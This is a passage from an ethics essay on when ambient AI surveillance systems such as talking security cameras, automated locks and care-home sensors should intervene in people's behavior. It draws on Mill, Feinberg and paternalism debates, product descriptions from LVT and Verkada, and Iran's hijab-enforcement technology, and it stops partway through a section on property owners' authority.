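# When Ambient AI Systems Should Intervene in People's Behavior

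## What these systems are and how they can respond

An ambient system is artificial intelligence built into a physical place, where it senses what people do and can respond. Its parts may include cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, door locks, vehicles and robots. A security camera becomes part of an ambient system when software interprets its pictures as they arrive and can set off a warning, but not if it only stores them. A headset assistant for restaurant staff, such as Burger King's, is also an ambient system.

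The operator runs the system in a given place. The rule-setter decides which behavior the system responds to. The rule-setter is often the operator, but may be a landlord, an insurer or a legislature. An observed person is anyone the system senses, whether or not they own it, use it or know it is there.

Philips Research proposed "ambient intelligence" in 1999, before the products existed, meaning homes, shops and offices that would recognize people and adjust to them without waiting for a command. The European Union then made it the leading theme of its information technology research for 2002 to 2006, with a budget of 3.7 billion euros. People were supposed to gain control over their surroundings by handing some of it to machines. *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (Brey, 2006), an early critique, describes four ways this could leave them worse off. A device may wrongly infer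 what a person wants. It may infer correctly but still push them towards one course of action by making the alternatives harder. It may serve the interests of a third party, such as a seller or the state. Third parties may also use the data it records to gain power over the person.

To illustrate the state's interest, Brey imagined a car that will not open its door because the driver has stopped in a no-parking zone. As a remedy, Brey cites a manual override, from earlier work by Jürgen Bohn and colleagues. An override suits a car, which has a driver and usually an owner in it, but it suits a public place badly, since a visitor to a shopping center has no switch for the loudspeakers. Brey also recognized that an employer's system would tend to serve the employer's needs over the employees'. In a security system, this is hardly a design fault, because the operator paid for a system that puts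 the operator's needs first.

In an invented example, a privately owned shopping arcade is open to the public and receives 20,000 visitors a day. Its cameras feed software that can detect smoking, fights and loitering after closing time. The operator also has loudspeakers, a large screen in the main hall, doors that lock by remote control, and a line to guards and police. All of this equipment is ordinary, but the operator still has to decide which detections, if any, should trigger which devices.

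### From sensing to response

Suppose a man lights a cigarette outside a shop in the arcade. A camera captures the scene (sensing). Software labels it "smoking", usually with a score for how well the picture fits the label (classifying). A rule links the label to a response and sets the hours, areas, minimum score and number of seconds for triggering it (applying a rule). The loudspeaker plays a message or stays quiet (responding). Last, the system stores the clip, the label, the time and any response (logging).

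A person could step in at any of these points, but in current products the main human choice comes earlier, when somebody writes the rule. Customers of the security company Verkada can pick from a menu of events for their industry or, according to its *Industry-Specific AI-Powered Alerts* (2025), describe their own in ordinary language. According to Verkada's *AI-Powered Alerts*, a site administrator can have the alert only notify named colleagues or add a loudspeaker message of up to 200 characters. The administrator makes that choice once, and the software then applies it to everyone who passes the camera, at all hours unless the administrator sets others.

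Newer software leaves even fewer decisions to a person. With Intel's *Live Video Alert Agent*, the operator types a question such as "Is there a fire?" and a vision language model, which can answer questions about images, checks the video against it. That one question covers both classifying the event and applying the rule. A language model can then assess how severe the event is and choose whether to take a snapshot or send a message to another program or device. A program that receives the message can operate whatever the operator has connected to it.

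"A human decides" can mean that an administrator typed an instruction months before the system responded, or that a guard looked at a video clip ten seconds before. Anyone who inspects such a system should ask when and where a human last made a decision before the response.

For the 2024 Olympic Games and other large events, French law allowed software to search camera images for eight kinds of event. CNIL, the country's data protection authority, lists them in *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?* They include abandoned objects, weapons, a person on the ground after a fall, a dangerously dense crowd and the start of a fire. The software may report an event to authorized agents, who check the alert, accept or reject it, and decide what to do. The law set this experiment to end in March 2025, and an amendment in the Assemblée nationale has since sought to extend it until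 31 December 2030.

### Watching and intervening

The French arrangement allows automated systems to watch people but allows only humans to intervene. Watching covers sensing, classifying and logging. A system intervenes when it acts on the observed person by speaking to them, showing them to others, blocking their way or bringing someone to them.

Automated monitoring raises objections even before a system intervenes. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that a smart camera analyzes everyone in view all the time, whereas the few people who used to watch camera footage did so more or less at random. Even if the arcade met every such objection, with signs posted, recordings deleted on schedule and the regulator satisfied, it would still have no answer for a visitor who asked why a loudspeaker ordered her to leave.

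This is partly because watching people and intervening in their behavior affect different interests. Brey treats privacy and freedom separately, and either can be harmed without the other. A door that locks when someone steps on a pressure plate, but records nothing, may trap that person without invading their privacy. A hidden camera invades their privacy without restricting what they can do. A lawful basis for recording determines who may have information about a person, but not who may direct that person's behavior.

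Mistakes are also harder to undo once a system has acted on them. A wrong label in a log does little harm if someone corrects it before anyone relies on it, but nobody can take back a loudspeaker announcement that forty shoppers have heard. In Government Technology's *Talking Agentic AI Cameras*, Steve Lindsey, the technology chief of the camera company LiveView Technologies (LVT), gave a common defense of automated warnings. He said that customers use the cameras to prevent crime, not prosecute it, and that where a prosecution follows, a human still looks at the video and makes the final decision. That review protects defendants, but it doesn't help the person who walked away when the voice told them to, because the intervention was over before any human looked. In the same article, Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to software acting on its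 own guess about what people are doing.

The line between watching and intervening is not always clear. A camera in plain sight changes behavior, which is one reason shops hang them where customers can see them. But a visible camera puts the same mild pressure on everybody, while a warning rests on a judgment about one person at one moment, and that judgment can be wrong. Inaction needs justifying too. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007) holds that doing nothing is also an active policy decision, and that both action and inaction must be justified. An arcade operator whose software detects a beating and alerts no one therefore has to justify that choice. The claim here is only that an operator needs reasons for intervening beyond its reasons for watching, not that it should generally leave people alone.

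### The response ladder

The Nuffield Council's report also arranged public health measures on an "intervention ladder", where each higher rung requires a stronger justification. The ladder runs from doing nothing or monitoring, through information and incentives, to removing choice. A similar ladder for ambient systems has six responses.

| Response | What happens | Example in the arcade |
|---|---|---|
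| Silence | The observed person notices nothing | The software counts cigarettes by the hour and alerts nobody |
| Prompt | A reminder or warning that does not single anyone out before others | A loudspeaker announces that the arcade closes in ten minutes |
| Public correction | A reproach that other people present can hear or see | A loudspeaker tells the man in the green coat to put out his cigarette |
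| Exposure | Others see who a person is, together with the alleged act | The screen in the main hall shows his face above the word "smoking" |
| Prevention | The behavior becomes impossible or much harder | After closing, a door locks before a visitor can reach the upper floor |
| Summons | Staff, guards, police or another authority come to the person | The software detects a fight and calls the guards |

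The order is only a rough guide to severity. *Snakes and Ladders* (Dawson, 2016) argues that no clear metric ranks the rungs of the original Nuffield ladder. Doing nothing and monitoring share the bottom rung although they are different activities. Building a cycle lane ranks above handing out information, even though a cycle lane restricts nobody. The ambient version has the same problem. A silent record that an employer reads six months later can hurt a person more than an announcement would. A locked stockroom door troubles almost no one, while showing a person's face on a screen may still affect them after they go home. A summons helps a visitor who has collapsed but is a serious threat to one who is sleeping in a doorway because he has no home.

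A response can even give people more autonomy than silence. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticizes the Nuffield version for assuming that every intervention reduces autonomy, and proposes a two-sided ladder, with one side for measures that increase it. The closing-time announcement belongs on that side because it lets visitors leave before they are locked in.

Dawson's deeper complaint is that people using a ladder are tempted to start at the bottom and climb only when a lower rung has failed. When two men are hitting each other, nobody should wait to see whether a recorded reminder calms them. But the ladder can also be read as requiring only the least restrictive measure that would achieve the aim. Dawson finds this reading close to trivial, arguing that no one would set out to restrict people more than the aim requires. That seems too generous, because some products go straight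 to public correction, and their operators and suppliers may never have asked whether a milder response would work.

### How two current products work

One of these systems is LVT's best-known product, a trailer with floodlights, strobe lights, a loudspeaker and three cameras on a 22-foot mast. Until 2025 the loudspeaker played recordings, such as a notice that the area was under surveillance. In April of that year LVT (2025) announced automated messages that identify a person by what they are wearing or holding. In *Meet the Smarter LVT Unit*, Baldwin (2025) explains that when a person stays in view long enough to set off a loitering timer, the unit calls out, "You in the black shirt and red hat—you are trespassing! Leave immediately!" No gentler message comes first, and no human speaks. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *LVT Unit Agentic AI Talk-Down* (2025), the descriptions leave out gender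 and race, and the software has successfully addressed someone in an inflatable chicken costume.

In its announcement, LVT says the feature can "detect, validate, and deter" with little need for a human. French law assigns the validating step to a human agent. The software also helps determine the response. Lindsey told Government Technology that the system distinguishes cases for its own lights and voice, such as loitering, from cases it should pass to a human at once, such as a shooting. Lindsey said it could be used against illegal dumping, drug distribution, prostitution and vagrancy, which puts people with nowhere to sleep in the same category as people selling drugs. In a demonstration video, two people carrying a blanket walk up to a parking ramp, and soon afterwards a voice describes their clothes and tells them to leave, which they do. The article mentions nothing else that they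 had done.

It is harder to tell whether the voice reduces crime. LVT's *Real-Time Crime Prevention With Agentic AI* quotes a customer as saying that high-risk crimes fell by 62% and grab-and-go theft by 69%. The quoted customer gives no time period or comparison site, and does not separate the effect of the voice from that of the mast, lights and cameras. Buyers can do without the voice, at least in the version for buildings, where all AI features are optional, according to Jacobs (2026) in *LVT Launches AI Deterrence System for Building Perimeters*.

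Verkada's product begins lower on the ladder and climbs. The operator first draws a "deterrence area" on the camera picture. Verkada's *Configure AI-Powered Deterrence* suggests triggers for it: any person who enters, or a person who stays for 15 seconds. A separate alarm area has a trigger of its own, for instance a stay of one minute. "Loitering" therefore means time spent inside a shape on a screen, and someone waiting for a lift home fits it as well as a burglar does. Once the operator has armed the cameras, the sequence that Verkada (2026) published runs like this:

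1. About three seconds after the trigger, a speaker plays a message that the operator wrote or approved. Verkada's example is "A reminder that this is private property. Please come back during business hours." This is a prompt.
2. If the person stays, the software composes a second message. When the picture is clear enough, it can include their appearance: "Hey you, with the red hoodie and backpack". An order to leave before the alarms go off follows. With anyone else in earshot, this is a public correction.
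3. If the person still stays, the software composes a final warning, which threatens "immediate action".
4. If that fails too, the system raises an alarm. Depending on the settings, a siren and strobe start, a live agent speaks through the loudspeaker, the operator's security staff receive a message, or the police come.

The fourth step depends heavily on the operator's settings. Once the operator has chosen them, no person takes part until the alarm starts. Verkada's *Configure an Alarm Response* describes a standard mode in which the operator's contacts get a call first and, by default, the police get one after five minutes if nobody answers. Another mode never sends the police. The operator can also set doors to lock automatically when the alarm starts, and they stay locked until someone releases them separately, even after the alarm is resolved. A human monitoring agent makes any call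 to the police. Verkada's *Emergency Dispatch in New Alarms* explains that under immediate dispatch, the agent calls the police before the customer and promises only "best efforts" to cancel if the customer then objects.

These systems are no longer rare. A third company, Alarm.com, sells a similar service under the name *AI Deterrence (AID) Autonomous Audio Response Service*. Rogerson (2026), in *Verkada AI speaks to potential intruders*, reports that Verkada has more than 30,000 customer organizations, though that figure covers all its products. Verkada's *AI-Powered Deterrence Now in Public Beta with New Capabilities* (2026) announces that the warnings now also work on door intercoms, which it recommends for shops, banks and schools, where many of the people within range have every right to be.

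Verkada tells customers that police may stop responding to a site if its camera covers a footpath and keeps raising alarms about pedestrians. It suggests playing a spoken warning when someone appears even briefly, and raising an alarm only if they stay. This spares the police wasted trips, but pedestrians still get the warnings. The operator may not know about them, since Verkada's *Announcing AI-Powered Deterrence* (2025) presents it as an advantage that customers need not be notified every time someone walks by. An arcade that used these settings would get an alarm about each visitor who stayed but none about those who left after a warning, including any who should not have been warned.

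## Deciding whether the behavior justifies any intervention

Before setting a loitering timer, an operator should ask whether it has a legitimate interest in how long people stay there. People disapprove of behavior for different reasons, and the reasons for breaking up a fight don't justify taking away an old woman's whiskey. The behavior people disapprove of falls into five kinds.

| Kind | How to recognize it | Example in the arcade |
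|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | The act injures or endangers somebody else, or takes what is theirs | A man punches another man |
| Offense | People who witness the act find it disgusting, embarrassing or annoying, but suffer no other loss | A man strips to his underwear beside the fountain |
| Self-harm that is not fully voluntary | The person does not know of the danger, or cannot weigh it at that moment | A woman reading her phone walks towards an open stairwell |
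| Voluntary self-harm | The person knows the danger and accepts it | A smoker lights up alone in the open air |
| Conduct merely disapproved of | Nobody suffers or witnesses anything, and the objection is to the conduct itself | Two men kiss in an empty corridor |

One act can give several possible reasons to intervene. A cigarette in the main hall harms people who breathe the smoke, annoys others who only dislike the smell, and harms the smoker. The operator has to state which of these effects it is responding to, because that determines when the system should stop intervening. If the purpose is to protect others from the smoke, the system should stop once they have left.

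### Harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, a rule philosophers call the harm principle. Mill applied it to "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as to legal penalties, so it covers a private operator with a loudspeaker. When a man's behavior doesn't threaten others, Mill wrote, his own good justifies reasoning or pleading with him, but not compelling him or making him suffer if he refuses.

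The case for intervening to prevent harm to others is simple, because an attacker's wish to be left alone counts for very little against the interests of a victim who didn't consent. Mill thought society could even hold people responsible for failing to save a life or protect the defenseless, though only in clear and grave cases.

The case against intervening starts with Mill's warning that harm does not always justify interference. For example, whoever wins a competitive exam harms the losers, but nobody should stop them. Control can also cause worse evils than it prevents. The main objection is that harm covers more behavior once it includes what might happen later. Mill observed that almost any legitimate freedom could fairly be described as making some crime easier. He would let a bystander stop someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime", but a loitering alarm rests on much weaker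 evidence. An operator that claims to prevent harm should be able to say who would get hurt and how.

### Offense

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the fullest liberal defense of restricting offensive conduct in *Offense to Others* (1985). He argued that offense can limit a person's liberty much as a nuisance does. For example, a shopper who has to leave a shopping hall to get away from an offensive spectacle can no longer use the hall.

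Feinberg did not think this settled the matter. He proposed weighing the seriousness of the offense against the reasonableness of the conduct. The seriousness depends on how strongly and widely people feel the offense, how easily they can avoid it, and whether they chose to expose themselves to it. The reasonableness of the conduct depends on how much it matters to the person doing it, its value to society, the character of the place, whether the person could do it elsewhere, and whether they are acting out of spite.

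Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, accepts that offense can impair liberty but resists the conclusion that it should be regulated, arguing that regulation can encourage people to take offense more often. If Simpson is right, an arcade that silences buskers whenever somebody complains may get more complaints, and its managers may then take the increase as proof that they needed the rule.

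Cameras in ambient systems record acts that nobody present has seen. In a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare assigns to students, Feinberg argues that people who would punish harmless, unwitnessed acts must appeal either to offense or, tacitly, to legal moralism, the view that society may prohibit conduct simply because it is immoral. If a camera records such an act in an empty corridor, the only person it could offend is the guard who later watches the clip, and the guard sees it only because the operator showed it. When an act had no witnesses, the operator should not count offense as a reason to intervene.

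### Self-harm that is not fully voluntary

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin says that X acts paternalistically towards Y when X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, does so without Y's consent, and does so only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. By this definition, a smoking ban meant to protect other shoppers is not paternalistic, and neither is a door that locks "for your safety" if the operator's real aim is a lower insurance premium.

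Mill argues that if a man is about to cross a bridge that is certain to fail and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky, people should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. Dworkin uses the same example to explain soft paternalism, which permits force only to find out whether the person knows what he is doing. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go, but a hard paternalist may sometimes stop him.

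Intervening in involuntary behavior can give people what they already want, which is hard to object to. The risk is that the definition of "involuntary" can be stretched. Smokers are addicted, drinkers are a little drunk, and teenagers are excitable, so someone who dislikes their choices can call all those choices involuntary. Pope, in a study of hard paternalism, accuses Feinberg himself of stretching soft paternalism to justify interference that is really hard paternalism. One safeguard is that soft paternalism should stop once the person shows that they understand the danger, so a system that can't receive an answer is badly suited to it.

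### Voluntary self-harm

In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) presents the simplest argument for intervening, which is that nothing counts against stopping someone's self-harm when we are able to stop it. Arneson also gives two liberal replies. Permitting paternalism may do more harm than good in the long run, and it may violate a right of autonomy whatever its results. In an earlier essay, also titled *Paternalism*, Dworkin found both replies in Mill and concluded that the first, which rests on consequences, supports only a presumption against interference that sufficiently good results could overcome.

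The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein start from evidence that people often choose badly by their own standards. Their proposal, which they call libertarian paternalism, is to arrange choices so that people tend towards their own goals, for instance by putting healthy food at eye level, while leaving every option open. Critics disagree about whether this manipulates people. Dworkin points out that much of it is not paternalism in the usual sense, since a warning label doesn't take away anyone's liberty.

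Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) goes much further, arguing that if people reason as badly as the research suggests, leaving a harmful option open abandons those whom the nudge fails to move, and the state should sometimes ban that option. Cigarettes are her main example. A ban must serve people's own long-term ends, be effective, do more good than harm, and be the most efficient means available. This makes Conly a weak paternalist in Dworkin's terms, someone who corrects people's means and not their ends. A strong paternalist would also override their ends, for example by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he truly prefers the wind in his hair.

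Critics answer Conly with versions of both liberal replies. They say that officials have biases too, and that making one's own decisions may be part of a good life, so a ban can make somebody healthier without making them better off. Conly seems able to answer the first reply for a measure as well studied as a cigarette ban. But even if she is right about legislation, her argument does little to help the operator of an ambient system, because she defends general laws supported by evidence about whole populations. A camera in the arcade picks out one smoker, and the picture doesn't show whether he wants to quit, has a terminal illness or enjoys smoking more than he fears it. The operator should leave people alone when they voluntarily harm themselves, or at most offer information they may not have.

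### Conduct that is merely disapproved of

In 1957 a British government committee recommended that sex between consenting men in private should no longer be a crime. The judge Patrick Devlin objected in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*. He argued that a shared morality holds a society together as much as its government does, and that society may therefore use the law to defend it. His test was whether an ordinary, reasonable person would feel real disgust and indignation at the conduct.

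The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had offered no evidence that tolerating private sexual conduct causes societies to collapse. Hart also accused him of treating any change in a society's morality as the destruction of the society. Devlin's argument is still the best one for intervening, because he tries to identify a harm instead of relying on dislike alone. But the harm is speculative, and his test would have justified enforcing many prejudices that later generations regretted. Mill had already attacked a similar idea put forward by temperance campaigners, who claimed a "social right" not to have other people's drinking weaken society. Mill objected that this would give everyone a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they should, which could justify any violation of liberty.

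Another argument for restraint is practical. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg noted that laws on private conduct are awkward and expensive to enforce. Police catch offenders only occasionally and at random, which leads to unequal treatment and blackmail, and enforcement diverts officers from serious crime. Ambient systems weaken part of this argument because a camera that analyzes everyone makes enforcement cheap and much less random, although its recordings give blackmailers more material. Anyone who opposed policing private morals mainly because of the expense now needs a better reason, such as Hart's or Mill's.

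### Whether it matters that a machine interferes

Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas introduced the term "technology paternalism" in 2006. As Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007) report in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, they defined it as the "uncontrolled autonomous action of machines that cannot be overruled by object owners". They argued that people should be able to overrule their devices, and that a device should limit an action only when the action leaves somebody else worse off, which is close to the harm principle. On this view, a worker who drills without safety glasses takes his own risk and must bear the consequences.

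The word "owners" makes the definition a poor fit for public places. The arcade's operator owns every camera and lock and can overrule them all, so nothing the system did to visitors would count as technology paternalism under the definition. The observed person, rather than the owner, should be able to overrule the system as long as only that person's interests are at stake, which would exclude a man who is hitting someone.

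Kinder and colleagues also doubted that the drilling example was so simple. They spent two years studying a British road maintenance company and found that it enforced safety rules partly because the law and its clients required it to, and because injured workers could sue. The workers sometimes found the rules patronizing, but they also used them. One two-man crew cited safety when it put off filling potholes in the middle of a road without proper traffic control. Technology is often introduced in places that are already paternalistic, and it may only enforce an existing rule. That correction is fair, but it leaves open whether the rule itself is justified.

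An operator needs the same justification for interfering with people through a device as through an employee. Suppose a guard has orders to tell anyone who stands near a shop for 15 seconds to leave, and to ignore whatever they reply. A visitor has the same complaint against this guard as against a loudspeaker that follows the same rule.

A guard can ask a visitor why she is there, hear that she is waiting for her son, and drop the matter. When Mill permits reasoning with people, he assumes that they can answer. Verkada's published warning sequence escalates to an alarm if the person stays, even if she gives a good explanation. Better software could respond more as a guard does if operators installed microphones and let a sensible answer end the warnings, but the system would then record more of what people say.

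The other difference is reach, since guards get tired, look away and can watch only one corridor at a time. Mill wrote that people's urge to impose their opinions on others is "hardly ever kept under restraint by anything but want of power", and an automated system supplies that power. Shoppers may put up with a petty rule that a guard enforces once a week, but the rule needs a much better reason if a loudspeaker enforces it every time. A device also bears no grudges, and a quiet message may embarrass someone less than a uniformed guard would. These are good reasons to choose a device over a guard, but only when the intervention is already justified on other grounds.

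Floridi (2015), in *Tolerant Paternalism*, looks for a way to help people without overriding them. Floridi defines tolerating something as knowing about it, disapproving of it, having the power to interfere, and refraining. That seems to rule out paternalism, which requires interfering. Floridi's solution is to leave people's options alone and interfere only with their ignorance, by giving them information and making them decide. For example, a speed bump slows down every driver, including an ambulance driver, while a visible speed camera warns drivers and lets them choose whether to speed and pay the fine, as they might in an emergency.

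The camera is an awkward example because a fine is a penalty as well as information, a distinction Floridi mentions in a footnote. A better example is a care home's front door. At two in the morning, the door could tell a resident that it is four degrees below zero, ask whether she wants to go out, and open if she says yes. Floridi treats this approach as a default, with exceptions where people cannot be well informed or where a mistake would be irreversible or too severe.

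### Four conditions and a train

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a stricter test for the cases in which somebody does override another person's choice. They list four conditions, three of them from the philosopher Alan Goldman:

1. The one who interferes knows what the other person would choose if well informed and thinking clearly, given that person's own goals and values.
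2. The other person is ignorant of some fact that would lead them to choose differently.
3. The circumstances make it impossible to tell them in time.
4. The burdens of the interference do not outweigh the risks of leaving them alone.

Their example is two friends talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he jumps onto a downtown train. The other grabs his hand and drags him off. The first friend is annoyed until he learns that he was on the wrong train. All four conditions hold. His friend knew where he was going, he had not noticed which train it was, there was no time to explain, and a tug on the hand is minor compared with a trip in the wrong direction. Stopping the train or injuring him would have violated the fourth condition.

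If an ambient system that can hold the train doors replaces the friend, the first condition fails, because the cameras show a man boarding a downtown train, as hundreds of others do, with no sign that he wants to go uptown. If the operator fixes this by linking the system to a travel app in which he has entered his destination, the third condition fails instead, because his phone could buzz to warn him. A connection that lets a system learn what someone wants often also lets it tell them about their mistake. Holding the doors would also delay everyone else, whereas an announcement that this is the downtown train would help him without overriding anyone.

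London and Heidari say that justified paternalism is probably rare, and they warn against reading their conditions as advice to build paternalistic machines. They also give a formal limit on any interaction between an AI system and a person, including a person who never chose to use it. Let Q be the set of ways of living open to someone, and v their considered values, as distinct from passing wants. M(Q, v) contains the best of these, meaning those that no available alternative beats. If Q′ is what remains after the system has acted, the interaction is permissible only if

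for every b in M(Q, v), there is some b′ in Q′ such that v(b′) ⪰ v(b).

For each of the best lives open to a person before an intervention, a life at least as good by that person's own values must remain open afterward. The system may remove options that do not matter to them. The person must also still be able to live above a basic minimum of health, safety, social contact and similar goods. Moving a shopper from one bench to another easily passes both tests, while moving a homeless man from the last dry doorway on a winter night may fail both.

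### Three cases in the arcade

If a man smokes in the roofed main hall, the shoppers around him breathe his smoke. This is harm to others, so the operator may respond, but only mildly, because one cigarette does little damage. If he smokes alone in an open courtyard, he harms only himself, and the system should stay silent. In Floridi's running example, a woman reminds a smoker of the risks and asks him to reconsider, which Mill would also permit. But cigarette packets already carry the warning, so repeating it over a loudspeaker would be nagging.

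Five teenagers sit on the steps by the fountain for two hours on a Saturday, talking and laughing but buying nothing. They are harming no one, and the suspicion that they might steal something later is the kind of inference Mill distrusted. Some shoppers find them annoying, but on Feinberg's scales the annoyance is slight and easy to avoid by walking around them, while meeting friends matters a great deal to teenagers, who may have nowhere else that is free and dry. Their age adds little reason to intervene. Mill exempted children from his principle because they need protection, including from their own actions. That would justify warning a boy who climbs the railings, but sitting on steps is not dangerous.

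The system should therefore not respond to the teenagers' loitering. It may respond if one of them blocks a fire exit or threatens a shopper, as it would with an adult. An owner might still claim the right to forbid sitting on private property, but that claim is about who may make the rules, not whether sitting is harmful.

In the third case, two men are hitting each other outside a shop, and the operator should intervene immediately. Software has no good way to tell from a picture whether the men agreed to fight, which might matter because Mill left people free to do what affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Even if they did agree, consent is not a legal defense to some assaults, and the shoppers nearby have not consented to anything. Mill's worry that control may cause worse evils still matters when choosing the response, since a siren could start a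 stampede, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

### From the hospital to the care home

Hospitals offer the best case for ambient systems that people cannot opt out of. In their 2026 *American Journal of Bioethics* editorial, *Ambient Intelligence as a Public Good in Healthcare*, Luenprakansit and Schulman argue that ethics centered on the individual patient cannot settle how to use sensors in shared hospital spaces, because the sensors capture patients, families and staff together. They propose treating the systems as a public health measure and asking six questions Nancy Kass developed for such programs. These cover the program's goals, effectiveness and burdens, whether milder alternatives exist, whether the hospital applies the program fairly, and how to balance its benefits and burdens. The hospital must demonstrate greater benefits when the burdens are heavier.

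Luenprakansit and Schulman's main example is a trial with two cameras in each of eight intensive care rooms. The cameras recorded vital signs, equipment, movement and treatment so that researchers could develop software to detect when patients get worse. The researchers informed patients through a privacy notice and masked faces, though with some errors. Luenprakansit and Schulman acknowledge that the system has yet to prove effective.

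The argument is persuasive for watching over people who may stop breathing, but it does not justify correcting anybody's habits. The editorial leaves individual care to the traditional principles of consent and respect for persons, which makes the intensive care rooms a slightly odd example. Those principles matter even more in a care home, where a resident's room is her home.

Suppose an 82-year-old resident with a clear mind drinks three whiskeys in her room most evenings, and her daughter wants the room sensor to alert staff whenever her mother pours one. London and Heidari discuss a very similar case, in which someone installs monitoring because they value an older person's safety more than she values it herself. They call this unjustified paternalism, and coercion if the family threatens to withdraw its help unless she accepts the monitoring. The resident knows what whiskey does. If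 a new medicine makes it more dangerous, a nurse can tell her in the morning, so the third condition isn't met either. And if those evenings are among the things that make her life worth living, an intervention that ends them also fails the formal test.

The system should not respond to her drinking. It may call for help if she falls or loses consciousness, provided she has agreed to have the sensor in her room. She could also ask for a reminder after her second glass. London and Heidari accept limits that people set for themselves in advance, such as software that blocks a drunk person's messages until they solve a math problem. Mill offers one other exception, which is that society may restrict the drinking of someone who has already been violent when drunk. The home may worry about being sued, as the road company did, but it should not present this concern for its own interests as concern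 for hers.

The last case is a man with advanced dementia who puts on his coat at two in the morning and walks towards the front door. It is freezing, and the road outside has no sidewalk. He was a baker for forty years and believes he is late for work. This is close to Mill's bridge example, because he does not know that the bakery has closed or how cold it is, and he does not want to freeze. The door that asks a question would not protect him, because he would say yes.

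The four conditions are harder to meet than they look. A diagnosis does not show what he would choose or that he can never understand an explanation. For people who cannot decide for themselves, London and Heidari point to substituted judgment, in which others try to make the choice the person would have made, given the person's known goals and values. Critics object that relatives and staff often guess wrong. In this case, though, they need to know very little, because almost nobody would choose to die of cold on the way to a bakery that no longer exists.

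Intervention is justified, and staying silent would be a serious failure. The intervention should keep him safe, which does not require sending him back to bed. His old habits suggest that he would like to be up at this hour, so having a member of staff sit with him in the kitchen serves his values better than locking the door. If he were instead heading for the fenced garden on a mild afternoon, the danger would be gone and the system would have no reason to respond.

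## Deciding who may set the rule

The arcade's owner might agree that the teenagers on the fountain steps harm nobody and still forbid them to sit there. People follow many rules that prevent no harm, such as dress codes and closing times, because they accept that the rule-maker has the right to set them. That right, called authority, has limits. A restaurant may require diners to wear a jacket at the table, but not after they leave.

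More than one party often shapes a rule. Suppose a loudspeaker tells a group of teenagers to move on. The property owner may have banned sitting because an insurer asked for it, the company that sold the cameras may have suggested a 15-second timer, and an AI model may have classified a girl tying her shoelace as sitting. Anyone who wants to challenge the warning first has to find out whose decision it was.

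### Legislatures

A legislature can bind everyone in a country, including people who voted against it. In a democracy it gets this authority from elections and open debate, and in many countries courts can overturn its laws. It publishes its rules before they apply, as France did for camera software at large events.

Iran's enforcement of the hijab, the headscarf that women and girls there must wear in public, shows how a state can exceed its authority. The morality police arrested Mahsa Amini over how she wore her hijab, and after she died in custody, the UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran in November 2022. According to the mission's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2025), the state used drones in April 2024 to check women's dress in public places in Tehran and southern Iran. That month it also reportedly installed facial recognition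 software at the gate of Amirkabir University in Tehran.

Police officers and vetted members of the public use a phone app called Nazer to report women they see in cars without a hijab. They enter the car's license plate and the place and time of the sighting. The app then flags the car to the police and immediately texts its registered owner a warning that the police will impound the car if the owner ignores such warnings. Since September 2024, users have also been able to report women in taxis, ambulances and public transport. UN News's *Iran protests* quotes Shaheen Sardar Ali, a member of the mission, calling the technology "very far-reaching and highly intrusive".

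The legal basis for all this is muddled. A new "Hijab and Chastity" law, with prison terms of up to ten years, was due to take effect on 13 December 2024. The Supreme National Security Council suspended it the next day, but the mission found that the authorities had already begun carrying out its measures. The president still had not signed the law by the time of the mission's next *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), but older laws continued to allow arrests. Officials reported more than 97,500 public warnings over the 2025 New Year holiday, and women in three provinces kept getting texts on their own phones. Between June and October 2025, the authorities also closed at least 50 cafes, restaurants and other businesses for serving women without a hijab, so an operator there who refuses to enforce the rule may lose the business.

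Iran has never let the mission into the country, so the mission works from interviews, documents and video, and asks only whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" something happened. The government rejects the mission's conclusions. In its *Clarification Note*, it calls its hijab policies "an integral part of Iran's cultural, religious, and historical identity" and complains that the mission ignores the country's cultural diversity.

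The appeal to shared custom has some force, since most countries have some law on public dress, if only against nudity. But a society as diverse as the government describes will include women who reject the rule. The UN's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) records that many women across Iran still go out without a hijab. Officials have called opponents of the rule "enemies" and refusal a sign of "mental disorder", according to a mission statement published by the Center for Human Rights in Iran in *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran's Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026). Officials who see refusal as an illness have no reason to consider the objections behind it.

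The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran counts hijab enforcement among the violations that together amount to gender persecution. A legislature has no authority to violate basic rights, even through a properly passed law. A bill also doesn't bind anyone until it becomes law, and an operator can check whether it has before switching a system on.

### Owners and employers

A property owner's authority comes from the right to decide how people use a place, together with the visitor's choice to come in. That is enough for a private club, but it is weaker in an arcade that thousands of people cross every day, some of them because they have nowhere else to go. The arcade's owner can still close at ten, keep people off the roof and keep the steps clear if they are a fire route, as long as the rule covers everyone. But owning the steps is a poor reason to ban teenagers from sitting on them while letting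 shoppers with coffee sit there.

An owner who posts house rules at the entrance to an arcade can't assume that everyone who walks in has agreed to them. A woman may not notice the sign, or the arcade may be her only dry way to the bus.

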